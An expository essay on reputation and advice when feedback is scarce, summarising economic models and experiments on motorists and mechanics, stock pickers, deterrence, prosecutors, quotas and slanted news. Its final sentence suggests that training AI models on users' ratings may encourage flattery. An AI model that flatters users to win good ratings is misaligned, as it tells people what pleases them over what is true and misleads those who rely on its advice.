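*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that showing motorists only a fixed number of recent periods helps little. When they see many periods, one motorist's refusal to hire leads to further refusals. Showing them only a few prevents the collapse, but the record then contains too little information to affect their decisions. Ely and Välimäki found, however, that the losses are avoidable if motorists also have long-run interests, presumably because a returning customer can gain from testing a mechanic he doubts.

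Sometimes a departure ends the whole relationship, not just one round. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2024) shows that a reputation may then be worthless even to a patient player whose actions everyone can see, because the relationship may end before she has time to build it. Luo gives two conditions that together restore the commitment payoff. The player must expect the relationship to last long enough to make good behaviour worthwhile in some equilibrium, and receivers with the same beliefs about her type must always act the same way.

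### One record with two explanations

Receivers may also have plenty of feedback but not know how to interpret it. Deb and Ishii (2025), in *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring*, mention eco-labels, some of which certify strict standards while others are fake. Their formal example can be restated as one about advice, in which a stock picker publishes her picks in a market that is either hard or easy. She knows which it is, but her potential clients don't. The table gives an illustrative success rate for each case.

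| | Hard market | Easy market |
|---|---|---|
| Careful research | 60% | 90% |
| Careless research | 30% | 60% |

In an easy market, clients can pick stocks themselves. They therefore hire a stock picker only if they are at least two-thirds sure that the market is hard and that she is careful. At first they consider easy and hard markets equally likely and think there is a 10% chance that she is committed to careful research. They expect a normal stock picker to be careless.

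If 60% of her picks succeed, she may be a committed picker in a hard market (initially 5% likely) or a normal picker in an easy one (initially 45% likely). Both explanations predict the same record, so the odds between them stay at 1:9 however many picks clients see. Clients never hire her, so a normal picker has no reason to do careful research, which is what clients expected. This is an equilibrium at any discount factor. If a normal picker did careful research in a hard market anyway, her record would only lead clients to believe that the market was easy.

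To escape, she has to show them which market she is in. In a hard market, careless research would do this, because it would give her a success rate of 30%, which nobody has in an easy market. Deb and Ishii use this idea to construct dynamic commitment types, which alternate between "signalling" actions that reveal the state and "collection" actions that earn the commitment payoff. With two possible states, such a type signals for two periods in every cycle and collects for one period in the first cycle, two in the second, and so on. After 100 cycles, signalling has taken up less than 4% of the time.

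Their theorem has three conditions:

- In each state, some action that earns nearly the commitment payoff produces signals that no other behaviour in that state can match.
- For any two states, some action in the first produces signals that no behaviour in the second can match.
- Receivers give some positive probability to the right dynamic commitment types.

A sufficiently patient player then earns at least about the commitment payoff in every state and every equilibrium, whatever other types receivers consider possible.

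Signalling only at the start may not be enough. In one of Deb and Ishii's counterexamples, each extra period of signalling improves the relevant odds by a factor of at most 1.5, but receivers consider a type that signals for one period longer at most a quarter as likely, so longer signalling never overcomes their doubts. The third condition seems the hardest to meet in practice, since clients would have to suspect that a stock picker is committed to returning to bad research repeatedly, at ever longer intervals.

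### Expecting too much of the committed type

Deb and Ishii's receivers are unsure how to read the signals, but they don't rule out the truth. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers receivers who do rule it out. In his restaurant example, suppose a committed cook serves good meals 90% of the time, but customers believe she does so 91% of the time. They are right about the normal cook. A normal cook can't reach 91% even if she works hard every evening, so in equilibrium her record fits their idea of a normal cook better than their idea of a committed one. If she always works hard, her reputation falls from 50% to 1% in about 7,800 evenings, and if she sometimes slacks, it falls faster.

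Vong's main theorem concerns errors that shrink towards zero. It applies when customers give some probability, however small, to "sceptical" models, in which normal behaviour explains the signals better than commitment does, whatever the cook actually does. A very patient normal cook then earns no more than she could if everybody knew she was normal, which is about 1.83 here. Vong takes the limit of extreme patience first, then lets the error shrink. In the opposite order, the usual guarantee of nearly 2 would return.

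This conclusion conflicts with the counting argument behind that guarantee. If the cook works hard every evening, the customers' mistaken idea of a committed cook adds only about 0.0006 per evening to the limit on their total prediction error. Each order of the cheap dish uses up at least 0.22 of that limit. So in the long run she faces at most about one cheap order in 370 evenings and earns about 1.99. She must earn at least that much in every equilibrium, and a smaller error brings the figure closer to 2, not 1.83.

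The theorem therefore appears to be wrong as stated, even for Vong's own example. Reputation does decline, but so slowly that a cook whose reputation has fallen to 1% can win customers back after about 20 cheap orders. The mistake is probably in the last step of the proof, which applies the limit of 1.83 to customers whose replies are optimal only on average. Such customers could judge her on long runs of meals instead of single ones, and would then rarely punish her for bad luck.

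Larger errors can still do harm. If customers expected 95% good meals from a committed cook, the guarantee would fall to about 1.8, no better than having no reputation. Expecting too little is harmless because, as Vong also shows, reputation keeps its value if the cook can match the record customers expect of a committed cook. If they expected 89%, she could match it by slacking on fewer than 2% of evenings.

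The two papers differ in what receivers need to know. Vong's customers care about the meals, so customers who predict them correctly know what to order. In that setting, a reputation can fail only if customers hold the committed cook to a standard that nobody can meet. Deb and Ishii's clients may correctly predict a 60% success rate and still not know whether to hire the stock picker, because the signal doesn't directly show them what they care about.

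Someone who takes advice can have both problems. He may not know whether good results are due to the advisor or to easy questions, and he may underestimate how often honest advisors are wrong. If he expects them to be wrong 5% of the time and the true figure is 10%, his error is as large as that of the customers who expect 95% of meals to be good.

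## What an advisor's messages reveal when the truth is never seen

Motorists who know only which repairs a mechanic has done can't tell how many of them were necessary. An investor who never learns how any asset performed has the same problem with his advisor, because all he has is a list of her messages. (He might also judge them by his own opinions, but we leave that aside for now.)

### Different rules, same record

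Suppose half of all assets are good, and the advisor always knows which. The table compares four rules she could follow.

| Rule | Share of "buy" messages | Share of messages that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Say "buy" exactly when the asset is good | 50% | 100% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 50% |
| Say "buy" exactly when the asset is bad | 50% | 0% |
| Always say "buy" | 100% | 50% |

The first three rules produce the same record. If the assets' qualities are independent of one another, the order of the messages doesn't help distinguish the rules either, because all three sequences look like tosses of a fair coin.

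Suppose the investor initially sees a 75% chance that the advisor is honest. Otherwise she is biased and wants to sell her bad assets and keep the good ones, so she always reports the opposite of the truth. Both types say "buy" half the time, so every message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and her reputation stays at 75%. The investor is right to follow her advice, since a "buy" raises the chance that an asset is good from 50% to 75%. A biased advisor gets what she wants, so she has no reason to change. This is an equilibrium at any discount factor, and her reputation lasts forever although all her messages are false. In Sobel's model, where the receiver learns the state after each round, an enemy like her could exploit his trust only once.

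This doesn't contradict the theorem on disappearing reputations, because the theorem requires that the investor's observations can distinguish honesty from other rules, and here they can't. An honest advisor's reputation is stuck too, and she can't raise it above 75%.

An advisor's messages can reveal a bias towards one answer even if the investor never learns whether they were true. The biased advisor in our first example says "buy" 75% of the time. If the investor knows that an honest advisor would say "buy" half the time, the biased advisor's reputation falls from 50% to 1% after about 35 messages. But he can't tell whether she is biased or the market is good unless he knows how common good assets are.

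Patterns over time can reveal a little more. Suppose the advice is about whether the coming month will be good for shares, and each month is like the one before two thirds of the time. An honest advisor repeats her previous message two thirds of the time and a coin-tosser only half the time, so about 78 messages are enough to expose the coin-tosser. But an advisor who always reports the opposite of the truth repeats her message in the same months as an honest one. An advisor could also invent a sequence of good and bad months with the right pattern and report that, and no test that uses only the messages could detect it. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) uses a construction by Jérôme Renault, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille to show that the advisor can make the invented sequence follow the real one as closely or as loosely as she likes.

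### What a normal player would prefer

The record can't distinguish these rules, so a receiver has to consider which of them a normal player would prefer. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that in some games this is enough to restore the value of a reputation. In its model, short-lived receivers see all of the long-run player's past actions but never the private signals she was responding to.

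The main example is deterrence. Each year, a country faces a new potential attacker, who either attacks or stays peaceful. The country's detection system reports whether an attack occurred and is right with probability p. The country sees the report, then decides whether to fight. Later potential attackers know in which years it fought, but not what it had detected. The country wants a reputation for fighting only when it detects an attack. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1966, a threat to shoot somebody who takes one more step works only if he believes that stopping will save him.

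The country's payoffs are:

| | Doesn't fight | Fights |
|---|---|---|
| Detects nothing | 1 | x |
| Detects an attack | y | 0 |

Both x and y are between 0 and 1, so in any single year the country would rather not fight. Suppose p is 0.9. A peaceful neighbour gets 1 if the country leaves him alone and −1 if it fights him, while an attacker gets 2 if the country doesn't fight and 0 if it does. Whether or not the country fights, the neighbour gets 1 more by attacking than by staying peaceful, so he stays peaceful only if attacking would raise the probability of a fight by more than 50 percentage points. If the country fights exactly when it detects an attack, attacking raises that probability by 80 points, from 10% to 90%. If this deters every neighbour, the country gets 0.9 a year on average.

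The older guarantees by Fudenberg and Levine and by Gossner don't help here. They limit how often receivers can mispredict what they see, but they allow receivers to explain it in whatever way is worst for the country. If everybody attacks, a country that follows the deterrence rule fights in 90% of years. So does a country that fights 90% of the time whatever it detects, and attacking is the best reply to that country. Luo and Wolitzky call such a reply "0-confirmed", because it is a best reply to some rule that fits the record perfectly. The older results therefore guarantee the country only what it would get from the deterrence rule if everybody attacked, which is 0.1. If y is 0.4, it could get 0.46 by never fighting.

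Luo and Wolitzky's improvement comes from comparing rules that lead to fights equally often. Suppose everybody is peaceful, but the country falsely detects an attack in 10% of years.

| What the country detects and does | Payoff | Deterrence rule | Fighting at random in 10% of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, doesn't fight | 1 | 90% | 81% |
| Nothing, fights | x | 0% | 9% |
| An attack, doesn't fight | y | 0% | 9% |
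| An attack, fights | 0 | 10% | 1% |

The deterrence rule earns 0.9, and random fighting earns 0.81 + 0.09(x + y). The deterrence rule is therefore better exactly when x + y is below 1, that is, when the country loses less from a fight after it has detected an attack (y) than when it has detected nothing (1 − x).

If x and y are both 0.4, a normal country that fights in 10% of years would rather fight in years when it detects an attack. Potential attackers know this, so they can work out when it fights from how often it fights. Luo and Wolitzky prove that a patient enough country then earns at least about 0.9 in every equilibrium, however small the initial chance that it is committed to deterrence.

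If x is 0.8 instead, the sum is 1.2, and the country prefers to fight when it has detected nothing. Staying peaceful then offers no protection, so everyone who believes the country is normal attacks. If commitment is unlikely enough, the country earns only about 0.46 in every equilibrium, no matter how patient it is.

### The general condition

Luo and Wolitzky call a rule confound-defeating if a normal player would strictly prefer it to every other rule that produces the same record, for all the replies that this record could justify. This leads to what mathematicians call an optimal transport problem, after the task of shipping goods from warehouses with fixed stocks to shops with fixed orders. Here the warehouses are the player's signals and the shops are her actions. Write γ(s, a) for the share of rounds in which she sees signal s and takes action a, and u(s, a) for her payoff, given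 how receivers reply. The problem is to choose γ to maximise

the sum of γ(s, a) × u(s, a) over all signals and actions,

while keeping the total for each signal equal to its probability and the total for each action equal to its frequency in the record. A rule is confound-defeating if it is the only solution, whichever 0-confirmed reply we use to calculate u.

A simpler way to check whether a rule is confound-defeating is to exchange actions within any group of cases, so that each case gets an action the rule assigned to another. The rule passes if every exchange that changes anything lowers the player's total payoff. For an advisor with two states and two messages, the only exchange that matters is moving a "buy" from a good asset to a bad one. Honesty therefore passes if she gains more by saying "buy" instead of "don't buy" when the asset is good than when it is bad.

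Under the main theorem, a patient player can secure her commitment payoff from a rule if receivers give some probability to a type committed to that rule, the rule is confound-defeating, and no other commitment type produces the same record. The proof supposes that she follows the rule in every round. If receivers start with a 1% suspicion that she is committed to it, Gossner's counting argument implies that they misjudge how often she takes each action by more than ten percentage points in at most about 920 rounds on average. Once their forecasts are accurate, they can work out what a normal player must be doing, since any other rule with the same record would leave her worse off. They don't need to find out whether she is committed, because they expect the same behaviour either way.

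The condition on other commitment types can be demanding. Suppose attackers also suspect that the country may be a type that fights 10% of the time regardless of what it detects. If everybody is peaceful, this type looks the same as one committed to deterrence, and arguments about incentives don't help distinguish them because neither type responds to incentives. Luo and Wolitzky provide a weaker guarantee for such cases. If attackers initially consider the deterring type nine times as likely as the random one, the country is still guaranteed about 0.69. If they consider it only four times as likely, the guarantee is 0.47, barely more than the country gets by never fighting.

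The theorem also helps solve the mechanic's problem. A good mechanic gains more from replacing an engine when the car needs it, so honest repair is confound-defeating. Luo and Wolitzky show that his business can survive if doubtful motorists still have to hire him occasionally, for example because their cars have broken down outside his garage. Even a small chance that a mechanic is committed to honesty then guarantees a patient mechanic a good income, although nobody ever learns which repairs were necessary.

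### Cheap talk and the cost of lying

An advisor whose messages are pure cheap talk fails the test. Suppose she earns the same commission on every asset the investor buys. She then earns as much by recommending a bad asset instead of a good one, so she does as well by tossing a coin as by advising honestly, and the investor can't rule out that she is tossing a coin.

Even an advisor who wants what is best for the decision maker can send uninformative messages, because her good intentions affect her choice of message only if he listens. In a babbling equilibrium he ignores her messages, so she does no better by sending an honest one than by choosing one at random.

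A slight dislike of lying can break the tie. Luo and Wolitzky illustrate this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if he thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge sees how often the prosecutor has recommended conviction but never learns who was guilty. If a normal prosecutor even slightly dislikes recommending that an innocent person be convicted, he will use any given number of conviction recommendations on the guilty first. The judge can then infer from the number of recommendations how reliable they are.

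| Share of cases with a recommendation to convict | Share of these defendants who are guilty, with a small lying cost | Same, if the prosecutor chooses at random |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 30% |
| 40% | 75% | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% |

If the judge thinks the prosecutor may be committed to the best such rule, a patient prosecutor can get a conviction in nearly 60% of cases. If the lying cost has a weight of 1% in the prosecutor's payoff, the guarantee is about 0.58. It holds for any positive weight, but the prosecutor probably has to be more patient if the weight is smaller.

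The lying cost makes the prosecutor's messages credible, but the judge may gain almost nothing from them, because the prosecutor can use that credibility to recommend as many convictions as the judge will tolerate. When the prosecutor recommends conviction in 60% of cases, following the recommendations convicts an innocent person in 30% of all cases, which is as often as acquitting everybody would free a guilty one.

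An advisor's messages can help an investor only if sending them carries a greater penalty when they are false. A fee for every "buy" message wouldn't help, because it would be the same for good and bad assets. If nobody ever learns the truth, a court or an employer can't impose such a penalty, so it presumably has to come from the advisor's own conscience. Pei cites laboratory experiments in which people were reluctant to lie. The investor must also know that the advisor has this reluctance.

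A small cost of lying is enough to make the advisor honest only if she would otherwise be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Suppose the advisor who wants to keep the good assets for herself gains 1 when the investor buys a bad asset and loses 1 when he buys a good one. For her to prefer an honest rule, the costs of one false "buy" and one false "don't buy" would together have to exceed 2.

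Lying costs can support many other rules of communication, including every rule that always sends the same message in the same state. More generally, Luo and Wolitzky show that a rule qualifies if we can arrange the states along one line and the messages along another, then link each state to the messages sent in it without any links crossing. A rule fails this condition if, for example, two states can each lead to either of two messages, and some advisors' best rules do this. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an advisor benefits only if the receiver's estimate is one third or two thirds. Her best rule sends each of two messages in both states, so the result doesn't cover it.

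### Rationing the messages

A receiver can also limit how often the advisor may send each message. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) studied such quotas for group decisions in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*. In one of their examples, two people vote on a series of questions, and each feels strongly about half of them. If they disagree on a question and only one of them feels strongly, that person should get their way. But if voters could claim to feel strongly about every question, they would. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each person make this claim on only half of the questions. Each voter then does best by saving the claims for the questions that matter most to them.

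Suppose an investor faces 100 assets, each with a 50% chance of being good, and sets a quota that lets his advisor say "buy" 50 times. The advisor earns 2 when he buys a good asset, perhaps because satisfied clients bring in others, and 1 when he buys a bad one. Without the quota, she would recommend all 100. With it, recommending a bad asset while a good one is available earns her 1 less, so she recommends the good ones first.

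Some errors remain because the number of good assets is rarely exactly 50. If there are 54, she has to leave out four of them, and if there are 46, she has to recommend four bad ones. On average, about four messages in 100 are wrong. With 10,000 assets, the average is about 40, or 0.4%. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, prove general limits on such errors. In their example, a regulator sets a quota on how often a doctor prescribes a painkiller. If the doctor has 100 patients, on average at most five get the wrong treatment.

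A quota based on a wrong estimate causes further errors. If 60% of assets are good, a quota of 50 in 100 excludes about ten good ones. Ball and Kattwinkel show that these errors are limited when the estimate is nearly right. If the regulator underestimates the need for painkillers by one percentage point and the doctor has many patients, fewer than 2% of them get the wrong treatment. They also prove that no other way of linking the decisions offers a better guarantee against such mistakes. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) similarly shows that a quota is the best decision rule for a receiver who wants to minimise his worst-case regret.

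But a quota controls only how often the advisor says "buy", so which 50 assets she recommends depends on her interests. If she earns the same from every purchase, she has no reason to pick the good ones. If she earns more from bad assets, she will recommend those first. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, with many decisions, quotas can implement a rule only if the person reporting can't gain by swapping reports between cases. This is essentially the condition that Luo and Wolitzky found for reputations. If a rule fails this test, other ways of linking the decisions can't implement it either, even with payments.

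### Long relationships without feedback

Someone has to enforce a quota, and a receiver who takes advice one case at a time may be tempted to ignore the quota. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos (2022), in *Goodwill in communication*, study what a long relationship can achieve without an enforced quota. An expert advises the same decision-maker indefinitely. The decision-maker never learns how good the advice was, and the expert never learns how far it was followed, so only the expert's messages can affect how the relationship develops.

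Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that an ongoing relationship without feedback is equivalent to a single conversation in which the expert can burn money, up to a limit, to make a message more convincing. In the relationship, she presumably gives up goodwill instead. A "buy" today might make the decision-maker less willing to listen to her next month. If she cares more about his buying good assets than bad ones, only a good asset may be worth that loss, so an ongoing relationship often helps. It doesn't help if she wants every purchase equally, because she would then be willing to give up just as much goodwill to sell a bad asset. They also show that without feedback, a relationship can't fully replace the ability to commit. If the expert can't get her commitment payoff in a single conversation, she can't get it in a long relationship either, however patient she is.

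Jain reaches a more optimistic conclusion by allowing small departures from perfect rationality. In his example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on a series of decisions about two reforms. Each time, exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank earns 2 if the lawmaker adopts reform 2, 1 if he adopts reform 1 and nothing if he adopts neither. The lawmaker gets 4 from a good reform, 0 from a bad one and 3 from doing nothing, so he adopts a reform only if he is at least 75% sure that it is good.

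In a single conversation, the think tank can earn at most 1 on average. If it could commit to a rule, it would recommend reform 2 whenever it was the good one and in a third of the other cases. Three quarters of its recommendations of reform 2 would then be right, which is just enough for the lawmaker to follow them, and the think tank would earn 5/3 on average.

Jain shows that the lawmaker can support this rule with a quota. Over 300 decisions, he accepts 200 recommendations of reform 2 and 100 of reform 1. If the think tank uses up its 200 early, he treats any further recommendation of reform 2 as a recommendation of reform 1. Near the end, this may force him to adopt a reform that he thinks is probably bad. A perfectly rational lawmaker wouldn't do that, and the think tank, knowing this, would recommend reform 2 every time. But in a long series, the quota forces such choices in only a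 small fraction of cases, so the lawmaker loses very little by keeping to it.

This outcome is possible, but nothing guarantees it. The think tank earns the same from any 200 adoptions of reform 2, so it could just as well choose them at random. In that case, only half of its recommendations would be right, and the lawmaker would do better to ignore them all. If the think tank even slightly disliked recommending a bad reform, it would use its 200 recommendations first on the roughly 150 cases where reform 2 was good.

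## When an advisor is judged by agreement with the receiver

A receiver who never learns the truth may still have an opinion about it, and he can judge an advisor by whether she agrees with him. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a newspaper that reports a successful cold fusion experiment. A reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will conclude that the newspaper probably has poor information or poor judgement. This is reasonable if his opinion is well founded, because badly informed newspapers print more false but surprising stories than well-informed ones.

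The advisor in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model is a news outlet with no stake in what its readers do. It only wants them to think it is well informed, because they will then pay more for its news. Its reputation is for accuracy, whereas the theorem on disappearing reputations is about a reputation for following a rule of conduct, such as always working hard.

### How agreement raises a reputation

Suppose a town has built a bypass, and residents think there is a 70% chance that it has reduced traffic. The local newspaper investigates and reports either that the bypass has worked or that it has failed. One newspaper in five is excellent and always discovers the truth. The others are ordinary and reach the right answer 80% of the time. Each newspaper knows which kind it is, and for now we assume they all report what they find.

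An excellent newspaper reports success with probability 70%. An ordinary one does so with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. By Bayes' rule, a report of success raises the probability that the newspaper is excellent from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.62) ≈ 22%.

A report of failure lowers it to 16.5%. Readers make both changes before anyone knows whether the bypass worked. If the truth then comes out, only accuracy matters.

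| Report | Reputation if the truth stays unknown | If the report proves right | If the report proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bypass has worked | 22% | 23.8% | 0% |
| The bypass has failed | 16.5% | 23.8% | 0% |

In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, people rated studies of the death penalty as more convincing and better done when the results supported their own views. Psychologists often cite this as evidence of confirmation bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that people who reason correctly from their existing beliefs would also rate the studies this way.

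### The incentive to slant

Suppose an ordinary newspaper finds evidence that the bypass has failed. If it initially shared the residents' opinion, it now thinks there is a 63% chance of failure. If the truth never came out, reporting success would give it a reputation of 22% instead of 16.5%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If the truth were certain to come out, an honest report would give it an expected reputation of 0.63 × 23.8%, or 15%, which is about 6.3 points more than the 8.8% it would expect from a dishonest one.

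Write μ for the chance that the truth comes out, and assume that the value of a reputation is proportional to its size. The newspaper reports honestly if

6.3 × μ ≥ 5.5 × (1 − μ),

which requires μ to be at least 47%. Below that level, it can't be honest all the time in equilibrium. But it can't always report success either, because a report of failure would then prove that a newspaper was excellent, and every ordinary newspaper would want to print one. It therefore suppresses some of its findings of failure.

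| Chance that the truth comes out | Share of failure findings reported as success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 21% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 14% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 40% | 4% |
| 47% or more | 0% |

For the case without feedback, Gentzkow and Shapiro give a formula. If θ is the readers' belief and π is the accuracy of an ordinary newspaper's investigations, the share is

(2θ − 1)(1 − π)/[θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π].

At this rate, ordinary newspapers report success 70% of the time, exactly as often as excellent ones. Reports then have no effect on reputation, so readers who see nothing else never find out which newspapers are excellent. (Without feedback there are also other equilibria, including one in which ordinary newspapers report success at random 70% of the time. Even a tiny chance of feedback rules these out.)

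The slant lowers ordinary newspapers' average accuracy only slightly, from 80% to 77.9%, but most of the harm comes when readers are wrong. If the bypass has failed, an ordinary newspaper reports the failure 63% of the time instead of 80%. The slant also increases with the strength of readers' beliefs. Without feedback, the share of suppressed findings is 9% if readers start out 60% confident and 29% if they start out 75% confident.

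The newspaper's own initial belief also matters. If it had thought success and failure equally likely before investigating, it would be 80% sure of its finding, and a 28% chance of the truth coming out would be enough to make it honest. An advisor who shares the receiver's opinions therefore needs more checking than one who doesn't.

Nobody in the model wants slanted news. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that if excellent outlets are rare enough and some slant would otherwise remain, forcing outlets to report honestly would benefit the outlets without hurting readers. An ordinary outlet can't get this benefit by promising to be honest, because readers don't see what it found.

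### Losing a reputation through lack of ability

A cook who pretends to be committed could keep up a committed cook's record forever but eventually stops wanting to, whereas an ordinary newspaper isn't able to keep up an excellent one's record. An ordinary newspaper that reported honestly would make its first mistake after five stories on average. If the truth came out after every story, readers would then know that it was ordinary, and it would lose its reputation for excellence without having misled anyone on purpose. A decline in an advisor's reputation for accuracy is therefore not evidence of dishonesty.

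### Rivals as a source of feedback

Competing newspapers can give readers feedback they would otherwise lack. In an extension of Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, one newspaper breaks a story, and its rivals then learn the truth and publish reports. The rivals report accurately because they care about their reputations and the truth may come out another way. Suppose the truth about the bypass would emerge 10% of the time without rivals' reports, and a reader has a 50% chance of seeing one. The chance of feedback is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%, which is enough to make the first newspaper honest. If the chance of seeing a rival's report were below 41%, some slant would remain.

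This works only if the rivals are independent. If one company owns all the newspapers, and readers know that they are either all excellent or all ordinary, the later reports always confirm the first one, because a contradiction would prove that they are all ordinary. A hundred newspapers then provide no more feedback than one. The extension also assumes that rivals discover the truth for certain, so we can infer little from it about newspapers that all rely on the same doubtful source.

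In *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, Panova (2026) finds that a second outlet can make honesty harder. In the model, outlets don't know how competent they are, and consumers decide after the first round of news whether to read one outlet, both or neither in the next round. Suppose competent outlets are always right, less competent ones are right 75% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. Under Panova's conditions, honest reporting then requires at least the following chances of feedback.

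| Consumers' initial belief | One outlet | Two outlets |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 45% |
| 85% | 90% | 71% |

At 80%, consumers keep reading a single outlet after an unwelcome report unless the report proves false, so the outlet can be honest. If two outlets disagree, consumers abandon the one with the unwelcome report unless that report proves true. At 85%, a single outlet would lose its audience after an unwelcome and unverified report, but it can keep its audience if a second outlet reports the same thing.

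Competition may also divide an audience that disagrees. Suppose half of the residents think there is a 70% chance that the bypass has worked, and the other half think the chance is 30%. A newspaper read equally by both groups has no reason to slant, because any report that pleases one group disappoints the other. But Gentzkow and Shapiro show that there can also be an equilibrium in which each group has its own newspaper, slanted towards its view. Without feedback, an optimistic resident would expect an ordinary newspaper to be right 77.9% of the time if it leaned towards success and 69.5% of the time if it leaned towards failure, so he would choose the first even if he cared only about the truth.

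### When certain feedback is not enough

Knowing that it will be checked makes the local newspaper honest only because its investigation outweighs what the residents already believed. If everyone, including the newspaper, had been 90% sure beforehand that the bypass had worked, there would still be a 69% chance that it had worked after the investigation pointed to failure. The newspaper would then do best to report success even if the truth were certain to come out.

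*Media with reputational concerns* (Sheen, 2019) describes a similar problem in reporting on governments. In 1964, US media reported a supposed attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin as fact, although evidence against the official account was available and the French newspaper *Le Monde* gave a very different account. Documents made public in 2007 showed that the attack never happened. Sheen shows that concern for reputation can be enough to produce such reporting, though censorship or political loyalty could also explain it.

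In the model, a government chooses one of infinitely many policies, only one of which is right. A media outlet investigates, then either endorses the choice or names another policy. Two independent investigators never arrive at the same wrong answer, so voters who believe the outlet is honest take its agreement with the government as a sign of competence. If voters have no other source of information, the outlet always endorses the government, even if the outlet is more competent than the government. Sheen calls such an outlet a yes-man.

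Feedback restores honesty only under narrow conditions. Suppose the government is right half the time, competent outlets 60% of the time and incompetent ones 20% of the time, and the two kinds of outlet are equally common. By Sheen's calculation, both kinds report honestly only if the truth has at least an 88% chance of coming out. A lower chance is enough if voters think the government is less competent.

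If competent outlets are right 80% of the time instead, even certain feedback doesn't keep incompetent outlets honest. When an incompetent outlet disagrees with the government, there is an 11% chance that the outlet is right, a 44% chance that the government is, and a 44% chance that neither is. The outlet's reputation becomes 80% if its report proves right, 20% if it makes an honest mistake, and zero if voters catch it endorsing a wrong policy. Endorsing the government gives it an average reputation of 36%, while honesty gives it 27%. Adding more outlets doesn't help, however many there are, because they can at most reveal the truth, which certain feedback already does. Improving the best outlets can even make honesty harder to sustain, since being right is then stronger evidence of competence.

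An incompetent outlet that behaves this way still endorses the policy that is more likely to be right, but it does harm because voters can't use its endorsement to judge the government. Sheen also considers only equilibria in which outlets don't randomise, so these conditions are for complete honesty. Partial honesty, such as a newspaper suppressing 21% of its unwelcome findings, may be possible with much less feedback.

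### Evidence from news and forecasts

Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts little slant where the truth comes out quickly. Weather forecasts fit this well. Rain or snow falls about 20% of the time when forecasters give it a 20% chance, and studies of their temperature forecasts find similar reliability. But people also act on weather forecasts, and Gentzkow and Shapiro acknowledge that people may be less willing to accept comforting errors when a mistake has immediate consequences.

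They therefore turned to sports, where feelings are strong and most readers have little at stake. Using the *New York Times* sports editors' picks for American football games from 1994 to 2000, they estimated how often the editors favoured each team after allowing for the betting odds. The editors picked one New York team, the Giants, more often than average and the other, the Jets, less often. Six experts at the *Boston Globe* picked their local team somewhat more often than average, though it wasn't the team they favoured most. These results are evidence against the idea that newspapers simply tell fans what they want to hear. They are weaker evidence about feedback, because they don't compare these picks with the same journalists' work on questions that take years to settle.

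Company earnings provide something closer to such a comparison. Analysts' forecasts are more optimistic for companies with volatile earnings, where errors are harder to detect, and several studies found that the bias shrinks as the announcement approaches. Both patterns fit the model, but each has another possible explanation. The economist Terence Lim, who documented the first pattern, thinks analysts are optimistic to stay on good terms with companies that give them information. The bias may shrink near the announcement because later forecasts can draw on more recent facts.

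To study competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro used data on 74 television stations in 58 US markets during the 30 days before the 2000 presidential election. They measured how much speaking time George W. Bush and Al Gore received on each station's local news, and scored the station by squaring the difference between Bush's share and one half. A station that gave one candidate 60% of the time would score 0.01. Scores were about 0.006 lower, or a third of a standard deviation, for each additional station with local news in the market. Adjusting for region, population and income hardly changed this result.

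The result is only a correlation across 58 markets, and other differences between the markets could explain it. The measure also doesn't closely match the theory, because unequal speaking time is not a false report and the analysis doesn't show whether stations favoured the candidate their viewers preferred.

### Experiments on the incentive to agree

Laboratory experiments can control what each side knows. In *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022), 94 participants played a game with balls whose outer shell and hidden core were each blue or orange. In half of the cases the shell always matched the core, and in the other half the two colours were unrelated. A reporter saw the shell and reported its colour, but could lie only by calling an orange shell blue. An evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the shell had been informative. The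 reporter earned more if this estimate was higher.

When 60% of cores were blue, an orange shell meant a 67% chance of an orange core, and honest reporting could be an equilibrium. When 80% were blue, the chance was only 43%, so the theory predicted that reporters would always say "blue". Reporters planned to be honest 49% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second. A stronger shared belief therefore reduced honesty, but by less than the theory predicted. Misreporting was common even though evaluators always saw the core. Because this feedback never varied, the experiment doesn't test whether more frequent feedback would help.

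Evaluators also judged a wrong report more harshly when it named the less likely color. With 60% blue cores, their average estimate was 35% after a wrong "blue" and 15% after a wrong "orange". Some difference is rational, because a wrong "blue" might come from a reporter who saw an informative orange shell and lied about it. In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Nunnari recommends judging experts by how accurate they later prove to be, not by the advice itself, which a receiver can do only if he eventually gets feedback.

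Asking receivers to rate an advisor's honesty is a poor substitute for verifying the advice. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) paired senders with receivers whose party's position was sometimes in line with the truth and sometimes not. Giving some senders an incentive to be rated as truthful made them less truthful, because they sent more false messages that suited the receivers' politics, and the receivers didn't notice. Training AI models on users' ratings may encourage flattery in a similar way.

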